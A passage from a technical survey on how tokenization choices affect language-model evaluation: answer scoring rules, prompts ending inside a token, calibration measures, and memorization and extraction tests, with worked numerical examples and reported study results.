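No scoring rule is best on every dataset. PMI was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, where it raised Llama 2 7B's score from 33.8% to 57.8%, but it lowered the average on PIQA by almost 13 points. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still varies the rule by dataset, dividing by characters for five, including HellaSwag and PIQA, and using PMI for three, including OpenBookQA. *Punching Above Their Weight* again found that dividing by characters was often better than dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA, though not for every training method.

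### When the prompt ends inside a token

All of these scores start from the probability of an answer given a prompt. The token-level version tokenizes the prompt and the answer separately and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Vieira and colleagues define the string-level version as

P(answer | prompt) = P(output begins with prompt + answer) / P(output begins with prompt)

Both probabilities on the right are sums over coverings, which include sequences whose last token runs past the end of the string.

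The two versions can differ greatly when the prompt boundary, where the given text ends and the scored text begins, falls inside what would have been one token. Suppose a multiple-choice prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model gives the next token these probabilities.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| space + A | 0.45 |
| space + B | 0.30 |
| space + C | 0.15 |
| space + D | 0.05 |
| a lone space | 0.01 |
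| space + some other character | 0.02 |
| anything without a leading space | 0.02 |

Now suppose the evaluator types a space after the colon, so the prompt is "Answer: ". The tokenizer makes that space a separate token. After it, the model gives the token "A", with no leading space, a probability of 0.30, which is the token-level score.

For the string-level score, assume that the text up to the colon has only one likely tokenization. The output continues with a space in 98 runs out of 100, which is the sum of all the rows but the last. In 45 of those runs the model writes the space and the A as one token. It also writes a lone space in one run out of 100, and an A follows 30% of the time, which adds 0.003. The string-level score is therefore

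(0.45 + 0.003) / 0.98 ≈ 0.46

We know from the prompt only that a space comes next, but the token-level score treats the space as a separate token, which it is in about one of the 98 runs. This can change which answer scores highest. If the model gave B a probability of 0.40 after a lone space, B would have the highest token-level score, but its string-level score would still be only (0.30 + 0.004) / 0.98, or 0.31.

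Real differences can be far larger. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the beginning of the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the one-eyed man is king", stopping just before "one-eyed". GPT-2 gave the next word, "one", a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the prompt, the probability fell to 0.0000005.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are you going to finish that?* why a small Llama model gave the letter "g" a probability of only 0.002 after "natural language processin". In the model's training data, "processing" was always a single token. Separate tokens for "process" and "in" are therefore evidence that the next letter is not "g", because otherwise the tokenizer would have used the longer token.

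To measure the effect on natural prompts, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. They ended this beginning at a word boundary, or at a punctuation mark in code, that fell inside a token. They compared this with ending it slightly earlier, at a token boundary. For Qwen3 32B, ending inside a token lowered accuracy from 94% to 15% in Chinese, from 89% to 16% in German and from 88% to 5% in code. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text.

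This problem mostly doesn't affect English tests, because the space usually belongs to the token after it, so a prompt that ends with a complete word and no space also ends at a token boundary. Chat systems put special tokens between the prompt and the reply, which has the same effect. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. A fill-in-the-blank test in Chinese could therefore underestimate a model's knowledge on many questions, even if every blank begins at a word boundary.

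### Repairing the boundary

The easiest fix is to move the space from the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. Biderman and colleagues' widely used evaluation program does this automatically. Gu and colleagues also put a space before each letter in the list of options, so that each letter is the same token in the list and in the answer. The space before the answer letter affects a model's confidence (see the next section).

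A more general repair, called token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's next token to begin with the removed text. In the example, it removes the lone space and allows only tokens that begin with a space. Their probabilities add up to 0.98, so rescaling divides each by 0.98. The combined token for space and A then has a probability of 0.45 / 0.98, and the lone space followed by A adds 0.003 / 0.98, which again gives a total of 0.46.

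Backing up one token isn't always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer ends "Hello, worl" with the tokens " wor" and "l". Removing the "l" leaves " wor", and the most probable next token that begins with "l" is "l" again. The model then writes "Hello, worlwide". To reach the single token for " world", the software would have to back up two tokens.

The complete fix is to sum over the prompt's whole covering, including sequences in which a token crosses the boundary. Vieira and colleagues approximate this sum with a search over characters. Hayase and colleagues sum over only the canonical sequences, which in the example would drop the 0.003 and hardly change the result. Xu and colleagues tested Hayase and colleagues' method and token healing on Qwen3 32B, using the prompts that stopped inside a token.

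| Method | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Sum over canonical sequences | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full repair needed only about one extra run of the model per prompt on average. These figures measure how well the repairs handle the boundary. They do not measure how much the repairs would raise scores on a knowledge test, because repeating a sentence is an easy task with one correct continuation.

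### Where a word ends

The same problem can occur at the end of the scored text. After "natural language", the small Llama model gave " processing" a probability of 0.788, but the tokens for " processin" only 0.0000135. These can't both be the probabilities that the output begins with those strings, because every output that begins with " processing" also begins with " processin". The score for the shorter string leaves out cases where the model writes the whole word as one token.

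Leading spaces cause a related error in the probabilities of complete words. Suppose the model gives the token " iron" a probability of 0.20 after the word "the". The token that follows " iron" starts a new word or a punctuation mark 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time it is "works", making "ironworks". The 0.20 therefore covers both words, and the probability of "iron" alone is 0.18. An evaluator who used 0.20 for "iron" and 0.02 for "ironworks" would count the 0.02 twice.

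The evaluator can fix this by including the end of the word in the string, for example by scoring "iron" with a following space or punctuation mark. That gives 0.20 × 0.9, or 0.18. If the given text also includes the space after "the", the evaluator divides by the probability of that space, as in the multiple-choice example. If that probability is 0.95, the result is 0.18 / 0.95, or about 0.19. Vieira and colleagues note that Oh and Schuler (2024) and Pimentel and Meister (2024) give methods for words separated by spaces, though under strong assumptions.

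In knowledge tests, raw likelihood scores favor an answer that is the beginning of another answer. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the score for "1" includes every run in which the model's full answer is "10" or "1914". The score for "1" can therefore never be lower than the score for "10", regardless of what the model has learned. Scoring each answer together with the line break that follows it removes this advantage.

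### Does summing over tokenizations improve accuracy?

Geh and colleagues tested whether choosing answers by marginal probability works better than choosing them by canonical probability. They used full-text scoring with the Llama 2, Gemma and Mamba models from their other tests, on random subsets of 1,000 questions from HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and SocialIQA, which is about everyday social situations. They tokenized the question canonically and summed only over tokenizations of the answer, using look-ahead importance sampling. They did not correct for answer length.

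Geh and colleagues used a separate set of questions to choose how many tokenizations to sample per answer. They drew up to 256, and for the test they used the number that had given the highest accuracy on those questions.

| Model | Dataset | Canonical accuracy | Accuracy with sampling | Change in points | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 59.6% | 60.4% | +0.8 | 41 |
| Llama 2 | SocialIQA | 44.1% | 45.4% | +1.3 | 238 |
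| Llama 2 | OpenBookQA | 30.8% | 33.1% | +2.3 | 7 |
| Gemma | HellaSwag | 54.7% | 55.8% | +1.1 | 256 |
| Gemma | SocialIQA | 48.7% | 48.9% | +0.2 | 140 |
| Gemma | OpenBookQA | 30.2% | 31.0% | +0.8 | 163 |
| Mamba | HellaSwag | 32.4% | 31.6% | −0.8 | 256 |
| Mamba | SocialIQA | 39.1% | 40.9% | +1.8 | 256 |
| Mamba | OpenBookQA | 16.6% | 22.3% | +5.7 | 1 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the nine cases, but this does not clearly support using the marginal. The same paper found that the marginal probability of such answers is almost equal to the probability of the canonical tokenization. If so, an accurate estimate of the marginal should choose nearly the same answers. Geh and colleagues expected accuracy to approach the canonical level as they added samples, and the gains appeared before the estimate had converged.

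The sample counts also suggest that the marginal itself is not the better score. If it were, more samples should help, because they make the estimate of the marginal more accurate. Yet the two largest gains came with one sample and with seven, and the average gain in the six cases with at least 140 samples was only 0.7 points. Geh and colleagues chose the number of samples on separate questions, which kept them from fitting it to the test, but an estimate of the marginal from so few samples is still rough.

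A single sample can be far from the true sum, as the look-ahead weights for "cab" showed. Such errors act like random noise in the ranking of answers. Noise normally lowers accuracy, but it can raise the accuracy of a model that does worse than chance. OpenBookQA has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. Mamba got 16.6% with the canonical score, and its largest gain took it only to 22.3%. Noise alone could explain Mamba's gain, but not the gains for Llama 2 and Gemma on the same dataset, since both started above 25%.

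Geh and colleagues' second experiment separated the two kinds of tokenization. They turned the canonical probabilities of the possible answers into one set of scores that added up to 1, and did the same for the non-canonical probabilities. They then mixed the two:

score = α × canonical score + (1 − α) × non-canonical score

With α = 1, this is the usual canonical method. Setting α to the fraction of the listed answers' total probability that falls on their canonical tokenizations gives the same ranking as the marginal. That fraction is close to 1 if the canonical and marginal probabilities are nearly equal.

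Suppose answer X has a canonical probability of 0.010 and a non-canonical probability of 0.00002, and answer Y has 0.008 and 0.00006. X has both the higher canonical probability and the higher marginal. The canonical scores are 0.56 for X and 0.44 for Y, and the non-canonical scores are 0.25 and 0.75. The marginal corresponds to an α of about 0.996. Y ranks first only if α is below 0.82, which gives the non-canonical score more than 40 times its weight in the marginal.

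The values of α that worked best on the separate questions ranged from 0 to 0.64. For Llama 2 on OpenBookQA the value was 0.02, so the non-canonical score had 98% of the weight, and accuracy rose from 30.8% to 34.0%, a larger gain than with sampling. The mixture improved accuracy in the same eight cases and lowered it in the same one, Mamba on HellaSwag. Geh and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in a mixture of canonical and non-canonical tokenizations, not in the marginal.

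Part of the gain may also come from correcting the bias toward short answers. The score from one look-ahead draw is the product, over all steps, of the total probability of the tokens that match the next characters. When the draw is canonical, this score is at least as high as the canonical probability, and the excess can grow with every token, so long answers would tend to gain more than short ones. Testing this would require repeating the comparison with length normalization or PMI. PMI itself raised Llama 2's accuracy on OpenBookQA by 24 points in Gu and colleagues' tests, about ten times the gain from sampling.

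The experiment gives some evidence that non-canonical tokenizations contain information about which answer is right. Using that information requires giving these tokenizations much more weight than the model does, so the score is no longer the probability that the model will write the answer.

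## Calibration and the event that a confidence refers to

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest score. Many evaluations also use the score itself as a measure of the model's confidence. A developer might let a model answer medical questions only when its confidence is above 90%. This threshold helps only if about nine in ten of those answers are right. A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, at every level of confidence.

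The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (bin's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 0.95 and it gets 48 right, or 80%. On the other 40 its confidence averages 0.55 and it gets 24 right, or 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

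*CALIBER* (2026) warns that ECE can mislead on its own. This model gets 72% right overall, so a confidence of 0.72 on every answer would bring its ECE to zero but would not show which answers were wrong. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

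### Four events

The probability of a short answer such as "red" can refer to at least four events: the model writes one particular token sequence, one particular string, any spelling variant of the answer, or any wording with the same meaning. The table shows invented probabilities for a model's complete reply to a question about the color of a car.

| Reply | Probability | Narrowest event that includes it | Total for that event |
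|---|---|---|---|
| " red" as one token | 0.40 | This token sequence | 0.40 |
| " red" as several tokens | 0.01 | This string | 0.41 |
| "red", "Red" or " Red" | 0.19 | Any spelling variant | 0.60 |
| "it is red" and similar sentences | 0.15 | Any wording with the same meaning | 0.75 |
| Any other answer | 0.25 | | |

Summing over tokenizations raises the string's score only from 0.40 (canonical) to 0.41 (marginal). If the model is right on 75% of questions like this one, its 0.75 confidence in the meaning is perfectly calibrated, but its canonical score looks underconfident by 35 percentage points and its marginal score by 34.

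*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration relative to a function that assigns every possible reply to a class, such as all the replies that mean "Paris". The model's confidence is the total probability of its most probable class, and its answer is right if the true answer belongs to that class. The same model can therefore be calibrated for one choice of classes and not for another.

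Accuracy and confidence have to cover the same set of wordings. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a grader that accepts "Mount Everest" when the reference answer is "Everest". If an evaluator uses such a grader but takes the probability of a single string as the confidence, the model will tend to look underconfident, because the accuracy covers every wording and the confidence covers only one. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) avoids this mismatch by defining both accuracy and confidence on classes of answers with the same meaning. It also points out that this confidence measures agreement among a model's replies, so a model can have a confidence of 1 and be wrong every time.

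Some common scores, such as the length-normalized probability (the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities), are not the probability of any of these events. For the three-token answer "chlorophyll" in the earlier example, the probability of the sequence is 1/64, or 1.6%, but the geometric mean is 25%. If the word were a single token with the same probability, both would be 1.6%. The model would be equally likely to write the word in both cases, but the confidence score would differ by a factor of 16.

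### Why a model trained on tokens can be calibrated on meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can become calibrated on meanings through ordinary training, even though that training rewards it for predicting tokens. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right on only 60% of such questions. Lowering the probability of every reply with that meaning would improve the model's predictions. If the model can easily learn this adjustment, training should already have made it. To make it, the model must be able to tell, before it writes the first word, how its probability will divide among the possible meanings.

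They tested this in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. For each question, they sampled 50 replies and grouped them by meaning, using another language model or simple text matching. Base models, which have only been through the first stage of training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in one word or a full sentence, and their size made little difference. Models trained further as assistants were often overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the one trained on example replies were better calibrated than the one trained on preferences between replies.

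Reasoning step by step also disrupted calibration, as expected from the argument, because the model can't predict its final answer in advance. On school arithmetic problems, base models' most common answer was almost always right but appeared in far fewer than 100% of samples, so the models were underconfident.

Sampling replies and counting them as text covers every tokenization, but the estimate is noisy. If the true share is 70%, an estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, far more than alternative tokenizations would add to the probability of an ordinary English word.

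The result also depends on temperature, the number that divides the model's scores before softmax. Nakkiran and colleagues left it at 1, which keeps the model's own probabilities. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that the fixed temperatures in common use gave systematically miscalibrated confidence in meanings, and that tuning a single temperature improved calibration.

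### One space before the answer letter

Even in multiple-choice tests, where a letter leaves little room for different wordings, evaluators disagree about how to tokenize the space between "Answer:" and the letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two common choices. In the first, the prompt ends with a separate space token and the evaluator scores the letter alone. In the second, the prompt ends with the colon and the evaluator scores a single token that contains the space and the letter.

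The study covers 15 open models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters. Its main test is MMLU, with 14,042 questions, but it also uses ARC Challenge, ARC Easy, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. It divides each letter's probability by the total for all the option letters and calculates ECE with ten bins. The table shows some of the MMLU results, with ECE in percentage points.

| Model | ECE, letter alone | ECE, space + letter | Accuracy, letter alone | Accuracy, space + letter |
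|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.40 | 1.74 | 56.25 | 57.95 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 20.34 | 20.36 | 57.43 | 57.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 0.50 | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.91 | 4.87 | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.88 | 3.05 | 69.38 | 70.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.10 | 0.72 | 81.93 | 83.24 |
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 12.00 | 4.05 | 23.65 | 24.39 |

Scoring the space and letter together raised the accuracy of all 15 models on MMLU, significantly for 13 of them. These gains were at most 2.5 points, but Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at the top of the ranking. The largest gain on any dataset was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. *Mind the Gap* reports this gain for HellaSwag in its text, but its full results show a gain of exactly that size on TruthfulQA, from 63.3% to 75.0%.

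ECE on MMLU fell for 12 of the 15 models, significantly for ten. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B and, by a trivial amount, Gemma 3 4B Instruct. The Llama model's ECE fell on four of the other five sets and stayed the same on TruthfulQA, so its exception may be specific to MMLU. A low ECE need not mean much knowledge. GPT Neo's ECE fell by two thirds, while its accuracy barely changed and remained close to the 25% expected from guessing.

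Further tests with Llama 3.1 8B support the view that tokenization causes the difference. When the options had numbers instead of letters, the two methods gave identical results, because the tokenizer always separates a space from a digit. Putting a space before each letter in the list of options, as Gu and colleagues do, reduced the difference but did not remove it. The combined token also did better when the prompt included five worked examples, and in tests in five other languages. In Chinese, it cut ECE from 7.2 to 2.1. When the model reasoned before answering, the accuracy gain was no longer significant, but ECE still fell from 6.36 to 3.75.

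The results of *Mind the Gap* are compatible with the idea that string-level scoring improves calibration, but they don't show it, because the paper compares two token-level scores and never computes the marginal probability. In the earlier example of a prompt boundary, the runs with a separate space token could change a letter's probability by about one point at most, so the combined token would approximate the string-level score well, while the letter alone would be a poor approximation.

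### Adding up the spelling variants

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, used a broader event. In one of their problems, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completes the sentence with the color he takes. For "red", they added up the probabilities of "red", "Red", " red" and " Red", and did the same for "blue".

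Lovering and colleagues also used a different standard of calibration, which required a model's probabilities to match the odds in the text rather than its confidence to match its accuracy. The text gave red a 50.2% chance, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. They measured such errors with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move to make the two distributions equal. A perfect match gets 0, and in an example with 51 and 98 marbles, putting all the probability on the rarer color gets 0.93.

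On the color problems, the 12 chat models tested had average errors between 0.30 and 0.55. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous color had an average error of 0.15, lower than every model's. Much of the models' error came from irrelevant details. For example, GPT-4o mini often chose whichever color the prompt mentioned first.

The choice of event can't explain this result for the GPT models. On the color problems, they assigned almost 100% of their probability to variants of the two colors, leaving almost none for other wordings or tokenizations. The base models assigned only 30% to 54% to these variants. If the rest included sentences such as "it was red", the true balance between the colors could be quite different, so Lovering and colleagues put little weight on those models' calibration scores.

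*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form of this check. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Only 0.10 remains, so "whirlpool bath" would stay ahead even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle". Other wordings can change the model's choice only if the probability outside the listed answers is at least as large as the gap between the top two answers. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, other wordings could have changed at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' choices.

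### The same answer after different prompts

Questions without listed options allow far more wordings of the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then held the answer, stated probability and grade fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the scores don't depend directly on the answer's length.

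The token score averaged 0.732 when the answers followed the prompt that had produced them and 0.149 when the same answers followed the bare question. ECE was almost the same, at 0.308 and 0.309, although the models looked overconfident in all 20 settings after the original prompt and underconfident in 18 of the 20 after the bare question. AUROC fell from 0.757 to 0.568 with the bare question, so the prompt also affected how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

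Kim and Kang compared the calibration of token scores and stated probabilities. Changing the prompt moved the difference in expected calibration error between the two by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average difference of 0.304. In eight of the 20 settings, changing the prompt reversed which one was better calibrated. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

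Most of the effect came from the instruction to give only a short guess, probably because it changes the model's wording more than its answer. After a bare question, a chat model may favor a full sentence, which leaves little probability for the single word "Paris" however confident the model is in that answer. The instruction might change confidence in the meaning much less, but Kim and Kang did not measure it.

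Two of their other results fit this explanation. When a model answered correctly, its answer averaged 0.833 after the original prompt, while the equally correct reference answer from the question set averaged only 0.460. When the models answered lettered options with a letter, the prompt changed the comparison of ECE by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it still changed it by 0.148 on one set and 0.343 on the other.

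The grading rule also mattered. Requiring an exact match with an accepted answer, instead of accepting answers that contain one or are part of one, lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%. When the prompt was the bare question, this shifted the difference in ECE by 0.181 in the token score's favor, simply because the lower accuracy was closer to the low token scores. Changing how ECE was calculated shifted the difference by at most 0.027.

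Reasoning creates another problem because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose a model reasons its way to 12 in 60% of runs and to 15 in the rest, and each time writes the answer it reached with 99% probability. Its answer tokens suggest near certainty in every run, though it gives 12 only 60% of the time. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found this kind of overconfidence in five open models on math problems. For every model and problem set, averaging token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave a lower ECE than using the answer tokens alone. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also takes a reasoning model's confidence from the final answer letter, so its token-level scores for those models measure confidence after the reasoning.

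Asking a model to state its confidence avoids the sum over wordings, because the stated number is meant to be the chance that the answer is correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to state their confidence. It averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%, and the models were most overconfident on hard tests. The choice of tokenization can't account for that difference. But stated confidence still varies with wording. In Kim and Kang's tests, models were 11 points more confident in the standard form of a correct trivia answer than in an accepted alternative.

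### How much miscalibration the choice of event can explain

An average score of 0.149 for answers that are right about half the time may largely reflect the many other ways to word the same answer, rather than severe underconfidence. This could explain most of the reported error for free-text answers. Sampling replies and grouping them by meaning would test this directly.

Switching from the canonical probability to the marginal would usually change ECE very little. If the answers stay in the same bins, ECE can't change by more than the average change in confidence. For a common English word with a canonical share of 99.9%, confidence changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. The change can be large for rare words. "Tongueless" has a canonical share of 47.4% under Gemma, so a confidence of 0.40 would become 0.84. An evaluator testing names, technical terms or Turkish answers can't assume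 that the effect is small.

In letter tests, including the space in the scored answer usually has a modest effect on calibration, but occasionally a large one. Across the 15 models in *Mind the Gap*, the median change in ECE on MMLU was 0.9 points, and the largest changes were 5.7 for Gemma 3 4B and 8.0 for GPT Neo. Such changes can reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct has a lower ECE than Gemma 3 4B when only the letter is scored (3.91 against 7.40), but a higher one when the space is included (4.87 against 1.74). The finding that Gemma 3 4B Instruct is much worse calibrated than its base version holds either way, because the Instruct model's ECE is above 20 with or without the space.

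ECE figures from different publications can be compared safely only if the prompts, scored tokens and grading rules match. Even with identical prompts, two models may differ in how they usually word an answer or in whether their tokenizers join the space to the answer. Comparing base models with chat models is especially risky when the score is the probability of one string. Chat models tend to concentrate probability on a single wording, so they can appear more confident than base models that assign the same total probability to the same meaning.

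## Memorization and extraction tests

A memorization test concerns one particular text, whereas the right answer in a calibration study can be worded in many ways. The difference between the text's canonical and marginal probabilities therefore directly affects the test's result. Developers often publish memorization results when they release a model, because a model that reproduces its training data can leak private information or copy books under copyright.

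### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

Researchers usually take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 (the prefix), and check whether it produces the other 50 (the suffix). They split the passage at a token boundary, which avoids the problem of prompts that end inside a token.

In greedy extraction, the model takes the most probable next token at each step, and the passage counts as extracted if all 50 tokens match. The test gives a yes-or-no result from a single output. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) still uses this kind of test, with longer prefixes.

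Greedy extraction can miss a passage that the model would often write. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from the model Pythia 12B in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. The first 36 tokens of the suffix were each the model's top choice, but the 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different token there and never returned to the training text. Sampling each token from the model's 40 most probable ones would produce the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

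Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate an extraction probability, which is the probability of producing the suffix s₁, …, s₅₀ after the prefix:

extraction probability = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

The model computes all 50 factors in one run over the existing text, so this takes no more compute than greedy extraction. If the extraction probability is p, the chance of generating the suffix at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 16.2%, six attempts give a 65% chance and 17 attempts give a 95% chance.

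The choice of test makes a large difference. Of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were in Pythia's training data, greedy extraction recovered 1.3% from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while 9.04% were extractable with unlimited attempts. The greedy test also showed Pythia 1B leaking more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, but the probabilistic test showed GPT-Neo leaking more for any number of attempts.

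To classify each passage, researchers compare its extraction probability with a threshold. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) use 0.001, or one success in a thousand attempts, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) also measures memorization by the probability of the suffix.

### The usual score covers one tokenization

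The suffix tokens in the formula come from the training data, which the tokenizer has split canonically, so the extraction probability is the canonical probability of the suffix given the prefix. If the model writes the same 200 characters but splits one word differently, the formula doesn't count that output, although a reader would see an exact copy.

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by running Pythia 6.9B on 250 Wikipedia passages, 1,000 times each, and the calculated and observed results agreed. But they counted a run as a success only if its tokens matched those of the original text, so the check doesn't measure how often the model writes the same text with other tokens.

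Comparing characters instead of tokens would fix this, because it accepts every tokenization of the passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* when they asked a model to repeat a 50-token passage. They had it generate 55 tokens, in case it split the same text into more tokens than the original, then converted the output to text, cut it to the length of the original and checked for an exact match. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) compares characters because its models have different tokenizers, and *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) counts matching characters in Japanese, which has no spaces between words. However, estimating a probability by comparing characters takes many outputs.

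### Near-verbatim extraction

Exact matching is strict even when the tokenization is canonical, because a continuation fails if a single comma differs. Near-verbatim extraction adds up the probabilities of all 50-token continuations within a few edits of the suffix. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues allow up to five edits, where each edit substitutes, inserts or deletes one token.

Scoring every such continuation is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given suffix in at most two positions. Sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 takes about 100,000 runs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead use a form of beam search. At each step, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. At the last step it keeps all 800 results, discards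 those more than five edits from the suffix, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of continuations within five edits of the suffix, and the search takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary runs.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 0.1431 probability of writing the exact suffix. Two close variants had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the near-verbatim probability was at least 0.3579. The full search raised this lower bound to 0.716, five times the exact figure. One of the variants was the most probable of the three continuations, so greedy extraction failed.

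The next table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that counted as extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data.

| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed close to zero for 5,000 passages that someone had added to Wikipedia after the model's training data ended.

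For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed only the near-verbatim test. The exact suffix had a probability of zero for 1,289 of them. In one case, the model wrote "money— that" instead of "money—that" with probability 0.777. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book.

Small differences in the text seem to matter more in these tests than alternative tokenizations. In half of the passages extracted from OLMo 2 7B, the exact suffix accounted for less than 0.03% of the total probability of near-verbatim suffixes. By comparison, at GPT-2's average gap between token-level and string-level likelihood on Wikipedia, the canonical tokenization accounts for half of the probability of a 200-character passage.

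### When the same text counts as a near miss

These tests count edits to tokens, so a perfect copy can count as different from the original. Suppose the training text is "a cab came to her door", with one token per word, and the model writes "cab" as two tokens, "ca" and "b". The test compares the first six tokens of each, and these differ even though the model wrote the same sentence.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
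|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | a | cab | came | to | her | door |
| Model's output | a | ca | b | came | to | her |

Hamming distance counts the positions where the tokens differ, which is five here. Every word after "cab" is correct but one position late. In a 50-token suffix, splitting the tenth token in two would normally produce 41 mismatches.

The results above use Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one sequence into the other. Here the distance is three edits: replacing "cab" with "ca", inserting "b", and deleting "door", which the extra token has pushed out of the comparison. A split at the next-to-last token requires only two edits, and a split at the last token requires one.

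A tolerance of five edits therefore accepts one split token, but two splits in different places normally count as six edits. Models tend to repeat a non-canonical split when a word comes up again, so a name that occurs twice in the suffix could put a perfect copy over the limit. Moving a boundary without changing the number of tokens requires fewer edits. For example, writing Hyp+no+patu+rist instead of Hyp+nop+atu+rist counts as two edits under either measure.

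Near-verbatim extraction thus includes some non-canonical tokenizations by accident, but it also includes different texts. Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found a training passage with the name "Mariano Rahoy", which the model completed as "Mariano Rajoy" with probability 0.97. The two names differ by one token. Two phone numbers might also differ by one token, and the wrong one would be useless to someone trying to steal the number. The near-verbatim probability can be above or below the marginal probability.

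Formatting differences can also make token-level tests miss copied passages. On *Winnie-the-Pooh*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues compared the five-edit rule with BLEU, which scores overlapping words and phrases in the text itself. With Llama 2 70B, 895 passages passed the five-edit rule and 1,012 passed with BLEU. BLEU accepted 123 passages that the edit rule rejected, mostly because of changes such as different line breaks or punctuation styles. Some of these continuations were 6 to 15 token edits from the original but were plainly the same text to a reader.

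Measures of string similarity can still miss memorized text when its wording has changed slightly. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) searched for the closest training example to each of 100,000 outputs from OLMo 2 13B. Two standard measures suggested almost no memorization, even though a human reader would clearly recognize some outputs as memorized.

Beam search could also provide a lower bound on the marginal probability. The basic version produces its candidates before applying any distance measure, so an evaluator could run the search for a few extra tokens, convert the candidates to text, and add up the probabilities of those that exactly match the training passage.

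### What top-k sampling does to other tokenizations

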